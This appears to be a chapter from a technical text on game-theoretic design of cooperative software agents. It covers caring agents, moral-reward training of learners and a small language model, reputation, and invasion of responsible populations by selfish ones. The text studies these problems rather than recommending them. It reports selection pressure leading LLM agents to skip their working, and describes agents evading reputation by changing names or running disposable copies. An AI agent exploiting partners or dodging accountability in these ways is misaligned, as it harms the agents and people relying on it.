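The agents in this baseline imitate the average behaviour around them, whereas reciprocity usually means treating others as they have treated you. A reciprocal agent would refuse to relay for a neighbour that had dropped its messages and go on relaying for the rest. The starting average also determines the result, because repeated averaging keeps the agents' probabilities near it. Random starting probabilities average 50%, so the agents stay near 50%. Had they started at an average of 90%, they would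 have ended near 90%. The comparison does not show whether caring agents do better than agents that retaliate.

### Supply chains and traffic lights

In *Modeling Application Scenarios for Responsible Autonomy using Computational Transcendence*, Deshmukh, Adivi and Srinivasa (2023) applied the design to two more practical problems. In a simulated supply chain, an intermediary holding a batch of orders can ship it now, at a high cost to itself, or wait for more orders, which adds a small bookkeeping cost but delays the sellers' goods. A selfish intermediary ships only when its bookkeeping costs exceed the shipping cost. As elasticity rose, caring intermediaries shipped sooner, and both total cost and total utility increased.

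The shorter delays are better evidence than the higher utility, because the algorithm adds other agents' weighted payoffs to each agent's running total. Utility can therefore rise with elasticity even if no agent changes its behaviour.

The traffic experiment used a grid of four junctions whose lights decide which lane gets green. Caring lights took account of the traffic arriving from neighbouring junctions. They produced shorter waits and higher average speeds than lights that served the longest queue or the longest-waiting vehicle. But those two rules used data only from their own junction, so the caring lights may have done better because they had more information. A fair comparison would give every light the same data. It is also unclear what a traffic light would gain by being selfish.

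### Extending concern to strangers

In the original network, agents care only about their direct neighbours. *The Triad of Identity, Trust and Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems* (Deshmukh, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, 2026) extends this concern to indirectly connected agents, on the principle that if A trusts B and B trusts C, A can trust C to some extent. An agent estimates its distance to an indirectly connected agent by multiplying the distances along the shortest path between them and raising the product to the power 1/(αn), where n is the number of links and α is a constant. If no path connects two agents, the distance is infinite and neither cares about the other.

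With α = 1, the estimate is the geometric mean of the links, so trust does not fade along the chain. If every link has a distance of 1, an agent ten links away counts as much as a direct neighbour. A designer who wants trust to weaken with each step would need a different formula.

The simulation placed 25 agents in a random network. Every agent played the prisoner's dilemma from the running example against every other for 100 rounds. The agents then updated their distances and played another 100 rounds. Deshmukh and colleagues ran each setting with 10 random seeds.

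| Elasticity | Games ending in mutual cooperation | Average total reward per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0.05 to 0.35) | 22% | 18,031 |
| Medium (0.35 to 0.65) | 64% | 26,125 |
| High (0.65 to 0.95) | 83% | 27,803 |

Two agents that tossed coins would both cooperate in 25% of games, so agents with low elasticity did slightly worse than chance. The result for medium elasticity is close to the 60% calculated earlier for two agents with a concern weight of 0.5 in their random equilibrium. This may be a coincidence, since the same calculation gives only 5% for a weight of 0.2.

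The rewards are too large for 100 rounds but fit 200, which would give each agent 4,800 games and an average reward per game of 3.8 at low elasticity, 5.4 at medium and 5.8 at high. If so, one agent exploited the other in roughly 41% of games at low elasticity, 31% at medium and still 16% at high, where mutual defection almost disappeared.

Deshmukh and colleagues also compared their caring agents with agents that moved at random and agents that played tit-for-tat but made a random move 10% of the time. The caring agents reached mutual cooperation in almost 60% of games, more than either of the other types. Tit-for-tat with random moves is a weak baseline, because one accidental defection can start a long run of retaliation. The shape of the network also affected how much agents earned. In networks with hubs or tight clusters, a few earned a lot and many earned very little.

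The simulations tested how often caring agents with different elasticities exploit one another. The paper also makes broader claims about exploitation, including that the model tolerates malicious agents and that an attacker cannot fool it by behaving well at first, but the simulations did not test these. Every agent in a run used the same strategy, and attackers appear only in a discussion of how the model might apply to cybersecurity.

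There is also a reason to doubt the defence against attackers. As in the 2022 model, an agent changes its distance by comparing shares of reward and cost, but the paper says costs are negligible here and can be ignored. If that means leaving out the cost term, only a positive term remains, so agents can move closer to others but never further away. If the term stays in with costs of zero, agents can still withdraw. A simulation with one persistent defector would show which version the program uses.

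### Learning agents with moral rewards

The agents in these simulations calculate utilities from a formula. Another approach is to give agents a moral goal and let them learn how to act by trial and error. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) does this with neural networks that represent virtues. *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) compares several moral goals in the same games.

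Their agents used Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method as the pricing programs described earlier, and could see both players' previous moves. Each pair played 10,000 rounds, choosing at random at first and then less and less often, and the researchers repeated this 100 times. The results for the prisoner's dilemma (with T, R, P and S at 4, 3, 2 and 1) were as follows.

| Agent | Reward in each round | Against a copy of itself | Against a selfish agent |
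|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | its own payoff | both defect | both defect |
| Utilitarian | the two payoffs added together | both cooperate | always exploited |
| Rule-based | −5 for defecting after the other cooperated, otherwise 0 | both cooperate | always exploited |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | both cooperate | always exploited |
| Equality | 1 for equal payoffs, less for unequal ones | both defect in half the runs | both defect |

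An agent that combined kindness and equality in equal parts behaved just like the kind one, so the equality component did not protect it.

The equality agent is the only moral agent that avoids being exploited, but mutual defection satisfies it as fully as mutual cooperation. It also exploited the other moral agents in 15% to 20% of runs. With much longer training, it slowly learned to cooperate.

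The rule-based agent's rule doesn't cover how to treat a defector, and after a defection both of its actions have the same learned value, 0. It therefore has no reason to keep cooperating with a selfish agent, so the 100% exploitation must come from how the program breaks ties. If the program had broken ties in favour of defecting, the agent would have cooperated with cooperators and protected itself from defectors.

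Selfish agents reached mutual cooperation with most of the moral agents in over 40% of runs in chicken and over 55% in the stag hunt, compared with none in the prisoner's dilemma. All these experiments used fixed pairs of agents. In a follow-up by the same three researchers, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), certain moral agents in a mixed population steered selfish ones towards cooperation.

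### Moral rewards for language models

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used similar rewards to fine-tune Gemma2-2b-it, a small open language model from Google. They gave the model the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and the players' previous moves, and asked it for the action that would score the most points. They called the actions "action1" and "action2" so that the model would not simply repeat material about the game from its original training data. They trained it for 1,000 episodes, against either tit-for-tat or another model in training, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

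Against tit-for-tat, a model rewarded with its own points learned to defect. Steady cooperation would have earned it 3 points a round instead of 1, so the training seems to have taught it to consider only the current round. A model rewarded with the combined payoff learned to cooperate. A third model, penalised 3 points for defecting after the other player had cooperated, almost never did so. Models trained selfishly for 500 episodes and then morally for another 500 behaved much like models with only moral training.

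The researchers tested the models on new action names and four other games, against an opponent that moved at random. The rule-based model still almost never defected after the opponent cooperated. It mostly defected after the opponent defected, which the rule allows, whereas the Q-learning agent with the same rule had kept cooperating.

The utilitarian model cooperated in every game, even where this reduced the combined payoff it was meant to maximise. In one game, each player gets 4 if both defect, 1 if both cooperate, and 0 if they choose differently. Against a random opponent, defecting produces an average combined payoff of 4 a round, while cooperating produces 1. The model had learned to repeat the action that maximised the combined payoff in training rather than to maximise the combined payoff in each game.

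The models' behaviour also changed when the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2". When they reversed both the rows and the columns of the payoff table, the selfishly trained models appeared more cooperative than the morally trained ones. The models had apparently learned to associate an action's position in the table with its meaning.

Computing the utilitarian reward requires both players' payoffs, while the rule requires only a record of the other player's last move, which is much easier to get outside a laboratory.

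*MoralReason* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to written moral dilemmas instead of games. Training a model to reason from rules raised its score for that kind of reasoning on unfamiliar dilemmas by 0.450, to 0.657. Virtue ethics was harder to teach.

### A checklist for judging a simulation

- *Predict the result by hand.* Put the payoffs into the choice rule before looking at the graphs. If the formula already gives the answer, the simulation has tested only the program.
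- *Set concern to zero.* Whatever cooperation remains comes from something else, such as randomness in the choice rule. Then rescale the payoffs and see whether the behaviour changes.
- *Check that every learned quantity can rise and fall.* An agent that can only become more caring will look as if it has discovered the value of caring.
- *Compare material payoffs by type of agent.* Averages over the whole population can conceal that the selfish agents are doing best, and utilities that include vicarious gains can conceal that the caring ones are doing badly.
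- *Add the opponent that the claim is about.* A claim about resisting exploitation needs at least one agent that always defects, and preferably another that cooperates until others trust it.
- *Give the baseline a fair chance.* It should have the same information as the new design and be a competent version of the strategy it represents.
- *Change the game.* Include one in which the usual "cooperative" action lowers everyone's payoff, and for language models also change the names and order of the actions.
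- *Ask about failed runs.* In about one in six of Tennant and colleagues' early fine-tuning runs, the model never produced a valid action, and they left these runs out of their analysis. They disclose this, but a reader who saw only the averages would overestimate how reliably the method works.

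## Making responsibility pay through repetition and reputation

In the simulated relaying network, selfish agents exploited caring ones because they lost nothing by doing so. They can lose a lot if they meet the same partners again, since a partner exploited today can refuse to help tomorrow. Repetition can therefore make cooperation the best choice even for an agent with no concern for others. Like an operator's payment for relaying, repetition removes the temptation to defect, so the good behaviour lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it.

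The agents don't have to understand any of this. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton's *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) applies a model of repeated meetings to organisms, including bacteria, which need only follow a fixed rule.

### How likely the next meeting has to be

Suppose B follows the rule that Nash described, cooperating until A defects and then defecting forever (permanent retaliation). If A always cooperates, its expected total is

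6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6 / (1 − δ)

If A defects, it gets 10 once and at most 1 in each later round:

10 + δ + δ² + … = 10 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good if 6 ≥ 10(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ ≥ 4/9. The general threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). Raub and colleagues derive the same expression for a game in which a buyer has to trust a seller and only the seller gains by defecting.

Tit-for-tat punishes less, so it sustains cooperation only at a higher continuation probability. Against tit-for-tat, A can defect in one round, cooperate in the next while B retaliates, and then defect again. A then earns 10, 0, 10, 0 and so on, worth 10/(1 − δ²). Always cooperating is at least as good if 6(1 + δ) ≥ 10, so δ must be at least 2/3. The table gives A's average payoff against tit-for-tat, weighting each round by the chance that it takes place.

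| δ | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate, defecting first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

A continuation probability of 4/9 means 1.8 rounds on average, and 2/3 means three, so neither requirement is demanding.

Both thresholds also appeared among agents that meet only once. A universalising agent cooperates with a cooperator if κ is at least 4/9, because defecting gives it a utility of 10(1 − κ) + κ. Under permanent retaliation, defecting gives a selfish agent an average of 10(1 − δ) + δ, the same expression with δ in place of κ. The expressions match because the universalising agent imagines that its partner will do as it does, and under permanent retaliation the partner of an agent that defects does defect from the next round on.

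2/3 is also the minimum weight an agent must give its partner's payoff to cooperate with a cooperator, because defecting gains the agent 4 and takes 6 from its partner. Against tit-for-tat, the defector also loses 6 one round later, so a selfish agent refrains from defecting if δ × 6 ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 2/3.

The two thresholds coincide when cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by the same amount whatever its partner does. For the relaying devices, both are 0.1. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) uses payoffs of this kind. With its payoffs, always cooperating, alternating and always defecting do equally well against tit-for-tat at a continuation probability of 0.2.

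Permanent retaliation also works in groups. In the four-agent public-goods game, a free-rider gets 22 instead of 16 for one round and then 10 in every later round, so the threshold is 6/12, or one half. But the only way to punish the free-rider is to stop contributing, which also hurts the other contributors. Everyone must also be able to see who withheld.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a further weakness of tit-for-tat. After one stray defection between two agents using it, the injured agent would do better not to retaliate. At δ = 0.9, retaliating starts a cycle of alternating defections worth 53 to that agent, while ignoring the defection restores cooperation worth 60. An agent bound to its rule retaliates anyway, but one that recalculates at every step would not, and a partner that knew this could exploit it. Permanent retaliation avoids this problem because once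 both agents are defecting, neither gains by stopping.

### What else repetition makes stable

Under the *folk theorem*, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the continuation probability is high enough and each agent's average payoff exceeds what it could guarantee itself against hostile partners. In the running example, an agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

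Repetition can also sustain very irresponsible patterns. Suppose B cooperates in every round while A defects in every second one, and both defect forever if either departs from the pattern. A averages 8 and B averages 3. B still does better by complying than by departing from the pattern, and the arrangement is an equilibrium once the continuation probability δ exceeds about 0.72. Colluding sellers can keep prices high through the same threat of punishment. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every value of δ.

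The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Raub and colleagues note that theorists usually assume players choose one equilibrium over another when it is better for all of them. This assumption favours mutual cooperation over mutual defection, but it can't rule out the lopsided arrangement, because A gets 8 from that and only 6 from mutual cooperation. A designer who relies on repetition therefore also has to make sure the agents start with the right expectations.

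### A known last round

In theory, repetition fails to sustain cooperation if both agents know which round is the last. Neither can be punished later for defecting in that round, so both defect. Their choices in the round before then have no effect on the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A known upper limit on the number of rounds is enough to cause this, even if the series may end sooner. Two agents with a contract for at most 1,000 exchanges would not cooperate in any of them.

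According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people play long games of fixed length much as they play games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. The backward induction argument that they should defect throughout requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain, and so on. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that slight doubt can restore cooperation.

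For example, suppose A will meet B exactly twice and thinks B follows tit-for-tat with probability q and otherwise always defects. Cooperating first and then defecting gives A an average total of 1 + 15q, while defecting twice gives it 2 + 9q, so A should cooperate in the first round if q is above 1/6. Software agents may come closer than people to the certainty that the theory assumes, particularly if they can read each other's code. The simplest precaution is to end the series after a random number of rounds.

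### Mistakes and how to repair them

Real agents also make mistakes. A relay may fail because of a collision on the radio channel, and the sender may mistake this for a refusal. *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2007) lists the inability to correct mistakes as a weakness of tit-for-tat.

If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by mistake, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. Over a long series, the agents spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. Each therefore cooperates half the time and averages (6 + 0 + 10 + 1)/4 = 4.25 a round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

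Rarer mistakes slow this decline but don't prevent it. If each agent takes the wrong action 1% of the time, the cooperation rate is 91% in the tenth round and 57% in the hundredth, so short relationships lose little cooperation. Permanent retaliation does worse in the long run because the first mistake, which comes after about 50 rounds on average, ends cooperation for good.

The obvious fix is to retaliate only after two defections in a row, but *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) points out that others can exploit such a predictable rule. An agent that defected every second round would never trigger retaliation and would average a payoff of 8.

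*Generous tit-for-tat* always answers cooperation with cooperation, and it forgives a defection, by cooperating in reply, with probability f. A single defection still gains the other agent 4, but that agent loses 6 in the next round only with probability 1 − f. In a long series, defecting brings no net gain if (1 − f) × 6 ≥ 4, so the rule can forgive up to a third of defections. If δ is 0.9, the limit falls to about a quarter, and if δ is 2/3, it falls to zero. The relaying devices can forgive nine defections in ten over a long series, because refusing to relay gains them little.

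*Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats its last move after a payoff of 10 or 6 and changes it after 1 or 0. If one of two cooperating agents using this strategy defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund reported the strategy's unexpected success in simulated evolution. It needs a higher continuation probability, δ, than tit-for-tat because its punishment is a single round at 1 instead of 6. Defecting gains 4 but loses 5 a round later, so δ has to be at least 0.8.

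| Rule | Average with a copy of itself, 1% mistakes | Average against a constant defector, no mistakes | What that defector averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 1.08 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 1/3) | 5.94 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 5.88 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Both repairs make an agent easier to exploit, so the choice depends on how common constant defectors are. It also depends on what other designers choose. If a win-stay, lose-shift agent meets a tit-for-tat agent, one mistake can start a cycle in which each receives 10, 1 and 0 in some order. Until another mistake ends the cycle, they average 3.67, which is less than two agents would average by tossing coins. No rule is best everywhere. In a rerun of Axelrod's tournament in the 2000s, tit-for-tat finished fourteenth out of fifty.

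An agent that knows it has made a mistake can make amends by accepting one retaliation without answering it. Software can often detect its own failures, for instance from a timeout in its log. But if agent B merely misperceives what agent A did, A doesn't know it has anything to make amends for, so one of them has to forgive.

### Many partners

The chance of meeting the same partner again falls quickly as partners become more numerous. Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of playing another round and meets one of k neighbours at random each time. The probability that it will ever meet its current partner again is

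0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1k)

This probability takes the place of δ. It stays above 2/3 with up to four neighbours and above 4/9 with up to eleven. With more than eleven, even permanent retaliation by the injured partner is too weak a threat.

Son and colleagues found a similar pattern among learning agents. They placed 32 agents on random networks, where each repeatedly played against its neighbours. Before each game, an agent saw only its neighbour's most recent move, which might have been against a different agent. When more than a fifth of all possible links existed, most runs ended in complete mutual defection, while sparser networks had less defection. Defection also increased when shortcuts brought agents closer together, even though the average number of neighbours stayed at four, so the number of neighbours was not the only cause. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster along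 short paths.

### Reputation and how to judge a refusal

If future partners learn what an agent did, they can punish the agent even if the injured partner never meets it again. The relevant probability then returns to 0.9, however many neighbours the agent has. But this requires other agents to observe the action, attribute it to the right agent, and agree on what it means.

Suppose cooperating earns an agent a good reputation, defecting earns it a bad one, and agents cooperate only with partners in good standing. An agent that refuses to help a known defector then gets a bad reputation itself, and its next partner refuses to help it. Cooperating with everyone is therefore safer than punishing defectors, and defectors can then spread again. A better rule takes the partner's reputation into account when judging an action, so refusing to help a partner with a bad reputation counts as good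 conduct.

Peña and colleagues tested every rule of this type. In their model, an agent's strategy depends on its own reputation and its partner's, which allows 16 strategies. A norm for judging an agent can depend on both reputations and both actions, which allows 65,536 norms. They examined all 1,048,576 combinations of strategy and norm in prisoner's dilemmas, chicken games and stag hunts. Agents occasionally failed to cooperate when they intended to, and were occasionally assigned the wrong reputation.

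A group of 1,024 combinations of strategy and norm stood out as highly cooperative and stable. In all of them, agents in good standing cooperate with good partners and refuse bad ones. The norm also matches the strategy, meaning that as long as an agent's partner follows the strategy, the norm approves of the agent exactly when the agent follows it too. A norm that doesn't match gives some agents that deviate from the strategy reputations at least as good as everyone else's, so they receive help that should have gone to others. Only two of the eight best-known rules pass this test.

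When errors are very rare, only 256 combinations keep out every other strategy in all three kinds of game. Agents that follow them also make amends by cooperating whenever their own reputation is bad, even with a partner whose reputation is bad too. When two agents in bad standing meet, with the payoffs of the running example, an agent that cooperates gets 6, regains good standing and gets 6 again in the next round, for a total of 12. An agent that defects gets 10 but stays in bad standing, so it gets 0 in the next round while it makes amends, for a total of 10.

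Without this provision, a matching norm can fail in chicken. Two agents in bad standing then defect against each other, regain good standing and cooperate in the next round, each earning P + R in total. An agent that gave way instead would get S twice. On the crash-prone server, P + R is 2 and 2S is 0, so the norm holds. If crash damage doubled, so that P was −8, P + R would be −2 and agents that gave way would do better.

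Agents that follow one of these 256 combinations don't need to know which of the three games they are in. But the record has to include both agents' standing at the time they acted, because helping a bad partner is right for an agent in bad standing and wrong for one in good standing. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) also links stable norms to consistency. In its theory, a norm gives an agent both a rule for acting on a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and a prediction of how the other agent will act. Only norms whose two parts are best replies to each other can be evolutionarily stable.

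The result of Peña and colleagues assumes that one observer judges each meeting and everyone accepts the verdict. If opinions are private, agent A may refuse to cooperate with agent B for good reason and still lose its reputation with agents that think well of B. A shared register would solve that problem but needs honest reports. Raub and colleagues note that users of trading sites such as eBay may have little incentive to give accurate feedback. Reporting is itself a social dilemma because it benefits everyone else.

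More information about partners can reduce cooperation. In a second experiment, Son and colleagues let agents choose their partners. When agents saw only a partner's last move, also showing them the partner's identity reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of meetings. A defector could learn to exploit one particular target, while a popular cooperator had to learn to retaliate against many different agents. When agents saw the last five or ten moves, cooperation recovered to over 50% and was no longer clearly different from the results without identities. These agents were still learning whom to punish, whereas Peña and colleagues assume that everyone already follows a common norm.

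### Leaving bad partners

An agent can also punish a defector by leaving. How much this hurts the defector depends on how many of the other available partners cooperate. If a proportion u of unattached agents cooperates, a defector that keeps changing partners averages 1 + 9u per round. When nobody in the pool cooperates, leaving is equivalent to permanent retaliation, and a 4/9 chance of playing another round is enough to deter defection. When a third of the pool cooperates, the chance has to be at least 2/3. If more than 5/9 of the pool cooperates, repeatedly exploiting new partners yields more than continued cooperation with one partner, however long the agent expects to keep playing.

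Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analyse a population of learners mathematically. Each agent cooperates with some probability, whatever its partner has done, and adjusts that probability after every short series of rounds. Cooperating costs c, and a cooperative partner is worth b. Pairs stay together only if both have just cooperated. In a series of two rounds, learning favours cooperation on average if

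b × V > 2c

where V is the variance of the agents' cooperation probabilities. Cooperating costs c in each round, and its advantage is that the agent keeps a partner who has just cooperated. That partner is a better prospect than a stranger only if agents differ. The variance of probabilities cannot exceed 1/4, so b must be more than 8c (Russell and colleagues print 4c, which doesn't follow from their formula). Longer series relax the requirement.

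Staying only after mutual *defection* has the same effect over two rounds, because an agent can then escape a probable defector by cooperating. If pairs always stay together or always split up, the population ends in defection. The failure of permanent pairs doesn't contradict the results for tit-for-tat, because these agents cannot retaliate within a series. Even under the successful rules, simulated populations of 1,000 agents split into a cooperative cluster and a defecting one. The initial differences can arise by chance, since agents that all started at 50% still formed a cooperative cluster if they learned in large enough steps.

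### Agents with no future to lose

None of these mechanisms restrains an agent that will not play another round. Many software agents exist for a single task, so their continuation probability is close to zero. An agent with a fixed budget of actions also knows when its last round will come.

Anonymous agents escape punishment even if they last for years, because nobody can connect a past defection with a later request. An agent that can easily change its name is in much the same position, since it can defect and return under a new name. It earns a payoff of 10 each time if others cooperate with strangers.

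One defence against name changes is to treat every newcomer as if it had a bad reputation, so that it must cooperate once for a payoff of 0 before anyone cooperates with it. An agent that keeps changing its name then alternates between payoffs of 10 and 0, as it would by alternately defecting and cooperating against tit-for-tat. Honest behaviour yields at least as much if δ is at least 2/3. But every honest newcomer also loses 6 on arrival, which is a large loss for an agent created to do two or three jobs.

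Copying also makes reputation harder to use, because an owner can run a thousand copies of a program under separate names, let one defect, and then delete it without harming the reputations of the other 999. Attaching the reputation to the program instead would make all its owners suffer for one owner's misconduct. If a hundred owners run the program equally often, each bears only about 1% of the damage that its own copies do to the shared reputation, so the owners are in a public-goods game again. Reputation works best if it attaches to the owner, who decides how the copies behave and will still need partners after the copies are gone. The agents must then give weight to their owner's future payoffs, because their own payoffs end with the task.

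## Checking whether irresponsible agents can take over

Repetition and reputation can give an agent a reason to keep cooperating with its partners. Over time, operators also change the population by replacing agents that earn little with copies of agents that earn more. A modeller therefore also has to check whether a few irresponsible agents could spread through a responsible population, and whether responsible agents could establish themselves among irresponsible ones.

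### The invasion test

In *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, Alger (2023) sets out the standard test of resistance to invasion. Agents of a common type (the residents) and a rare type (the mutants) meet in random pairs. Almost every partner is a resident, so the modeller first compares how well the two types do against residents. If they tie, residents must do better against mutants than mutants do against each other to resist invasion.

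*Replicator dynamics* extend this test to any mixture of types. The share of a type grows or shrinks in proportion to the gap between its average payoff and the population's. If type A makes up a share p of the population and type B the rest, then

rate of change of p = p × (1 − p) × (A's average payoff − B's average payoff)

Suppose the two types are tit-for-tat agents and constant defectors, with the payoffs of the running example and a continuation probability δ of 0.9. Their expected totals from one series of rounds are as follows.

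| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 60 | 9 |
| **Constant defector** | 19 | 10 |

If p is the share of tit-for-tat agents, they average 9 + 51p and the defectors average 10 + 9p. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if it makes up more than 1 in 42 of the population, and dies out below that. A very small group of either type cannot take over from the other, but tit-for-tat needs a much smaller share to displace defectors than defectors need to displace tit-for-tat. The threshold falls as relationships lengthen, from 1 in 2 when δ is 0.5 to 1 in 7 when it is 2/3 and 1 in 492 when it is 0.99.

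Replicator dynamics leave out luck, which matters in small populations. A common alternative is imitation by the *Fermi rule*, in which an agent picks another at random and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (the other's payoff − its own payoff)))

The selection strength β determines how much payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, an agent copies another with probability 1/2 regardless of payoffs, and at high values agents almost always copy whoever earns more. Because agents sometimes copy one that earns less, a type can spread even when it starts below its threshold. In a population of 20, with payoffs averaged per round and β = 1, a single tit-for-tat agent eventually takes over from 19 defectors in about 21% of cases, compared with 5% if payoffs made no difference. A single defector among 19 tit-for-tat agents has practically no chance of taking over.

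### Invaders that arrive together

Tit-for-tat can resist constant defectors and still be vulnerable to a mixture of other strategies. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy (a rule that never randomises) resists every mixture of invaders in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the probability of another round is high enough.

Suppose two rare types join a tit-for-tat population. Suspicious agents defect in the first round and then copy their partner's last move. Tolerant agents retaliate only after two defections in a row. Tolerant agents earn 60 against residents and against each other, as residents do. But when a resident meets a suspicious agent, the two take turns defecting and the resident averages 47. When a tolerant agent meets a suspicious agent, it overlooks the first defection, both then cooperate, and the tolerant agent averages 54. Tolerant agents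 therefore earn slightly more than residents and spread, although they would have no advantage without the suspicious agents.

The same method works against any pure strategy, because a pure strategy always reacts to a given deviation in the same way. One invader deviates and rewards the opposite reaction. A second behaves like the residents, except that it reacts in the way the first invader rewards. Constant defectors are also vulnerable, because an invader could offer cooperation once and continue only with partners that cooperate in return.

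One reply is that real agents make mistakes. In the proof, residents never deviate among themselves, so reacting poorly to deviations doesn't lower their payoffs until invaders arrive. If everyone occasionally errs, residents face every deviation from one another. Boyd showed in 1989 that a strategy can then be stable, provided that each of its reactions is strictly the best reply to others using the same strategy. With the payoffs of the running example, win-stay, lose-shift meets this condition when δ is above 0.8. Tit-for-tat does not, because an agent facing a tit-for-tat player would do better to ignore a mistaken defection than to retaliate.

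A second reply is that the decline may be slow enough to catch. At δ = 0.9, a constant defector earns 100 from an unconditional cooperator and 19 from a tit-for-tat agent, while the residents earn 60. Unconditional cooperators can therefore drift up to about half the population before defectors can invade. Until then everyone cooperates, so an operator who monitors only the cooperation rate will miss the decline. A better check is to occasionally defect against a sample of agents and count how many retaliate.

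### What decides which agents get copied

These calculations assume that operators copy the agents with the highest material payoff. Suppose fully caring agents (g = 1), which always cooperate, play single rounds against selfish agents, which always defect. If p is the share of caring agents, the average material payoffs are as follows.

| What decides who gets copied | Caring agents | Selfish agents |
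|---|---|---|
| Material payoff | 6p | 1 + 9p |
| Weighted utility | 5 + p | 1 + 9p |

If material payoff determines which type spreads, the selfish agents do better at every value of p and the caring ones die out. If weighted utility determines it, the caring agents do better while they are in the minority, and the population settles at half caring and half selfish. At that point, the caring agents receive an average material payoff of 3 and the selfish ones 5.5.

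The second result is not reassuring, because it depends on dividing the caring agents' utility by 1 + g, which never affects what an agent chooses. Without the division, these agents have utility 10 + 2p and take over completely. Utilities on different scales cannot be compared, so selection has to act on a measured quantity.

The criteria for selecting agents differ between deployments. An operator may keep the most profitable agents, users may choose the agents that serve them best, and a developer may retrain agents on ratings. All three can favour an agent that exploits others. In the simulated relaying network, for instance, selfish agents earned more than caring ones, so operators who copied the top earners would have spread selfishness. If a platform instead ranked agents by the combined payoff of everyone in their meetings, caring agents would score 10 + 2p and selfish ones 2 + 8p,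 so the caring ones would spread.

Selection can also change traits that nobody meant to select. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 copies of the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 different system prompts (standing instructions) and had them solve arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They replaced bankrupt agents with new ones that used altered copies of successful agents' prompts. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When it charged agents for each unit of text they produced and did not penalise errors, accuracy fell to 10%, because the prompts that made agents write less also made them skip their working. The agents never learned the payment rule and received no feedback.

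An agent that uses text to consider other people's interests could lose out in the same way, although arithmetic is not a social dilemma. Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a version in which they replaced agents at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it may reflect a tendency of the rewriting model to elaborate prompts. Without such a control, a modeller could mistake an effect of the copying process for an effect of selection.

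### Meeting one's own kind

In models of *preference evolution*, agents inherit goals and choose their own actions. Material payoffs then determine which goals spread. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) studies the case where agents cannot see each other's goals. Its result depends on *assortment*, the tendency of agents to meet their own type more often than chance would produce. The paper measures assortment by σ, the probability that a very rare mutant meets another mutant, which is zero with random pairing. For software agents, σ would be higher if a platform matched them by version, or if one operator's agents mostly dealt with each other.

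In the running example, a rare cooperator among defectors averages 6σ while the defectors get 1, so cooperators can invade if σ is above 1/6. A rare defector among cooperators averages 10 − 9σ while the cooperators get 6, so cooperators resist defectors if σ is above 4/9. Between these two values, each type can invade the other, so they coexist.

These are also the thresholds for a universalising agent, which gives weight κ to what it would get if the other player did the same. If κ equals σ, the agent's utility from an action equals the average material payoff a rare mutant would get by taking it. Residents with that weight already do whatever would earn a mutant the most, so no mutant can do better. Alger and Weibull conclude that the stable weight on morality equals the degree of assortment, so under random pairing the stable agents are selfish.

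If agents can randomise, Alger and Weibull's 2012 working paper implies thresholds of 1/9 and 2/3 instead. At σ = 0.5, for example, cooperators resist constant defectors but not mutants that defect one time in ten, whose average payoff is about 6.09. Testing only against constant defectors would miss this weakness.

Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, dispute the implication that universalising agents outcompete caring ones. The definition of stability requires residents to earn more than mutants in every equilibrium, so a type automatically counts as stable if there is no equilibrium. They construct a public-goods game in which this happens. When they close this loophole by letting agents randomise or take different roles, either caring agents can invade or the two types behave almost identically. In the running example, if agents can randomise,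 both types cooperate with the same probability when g equals κ, so selection could not favour one over the other.

### When agents can see each other's goals

When agents can see each other's goals, those goals affect how others behave, so having an unselfish goal can benefit an agent. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) summarises earlier work by Dekel and colleagues on agents paired at random. They found that only efficient outcomes can survive if goals are fully visible, and that self-interested behaviour is robust if goals are hidden.

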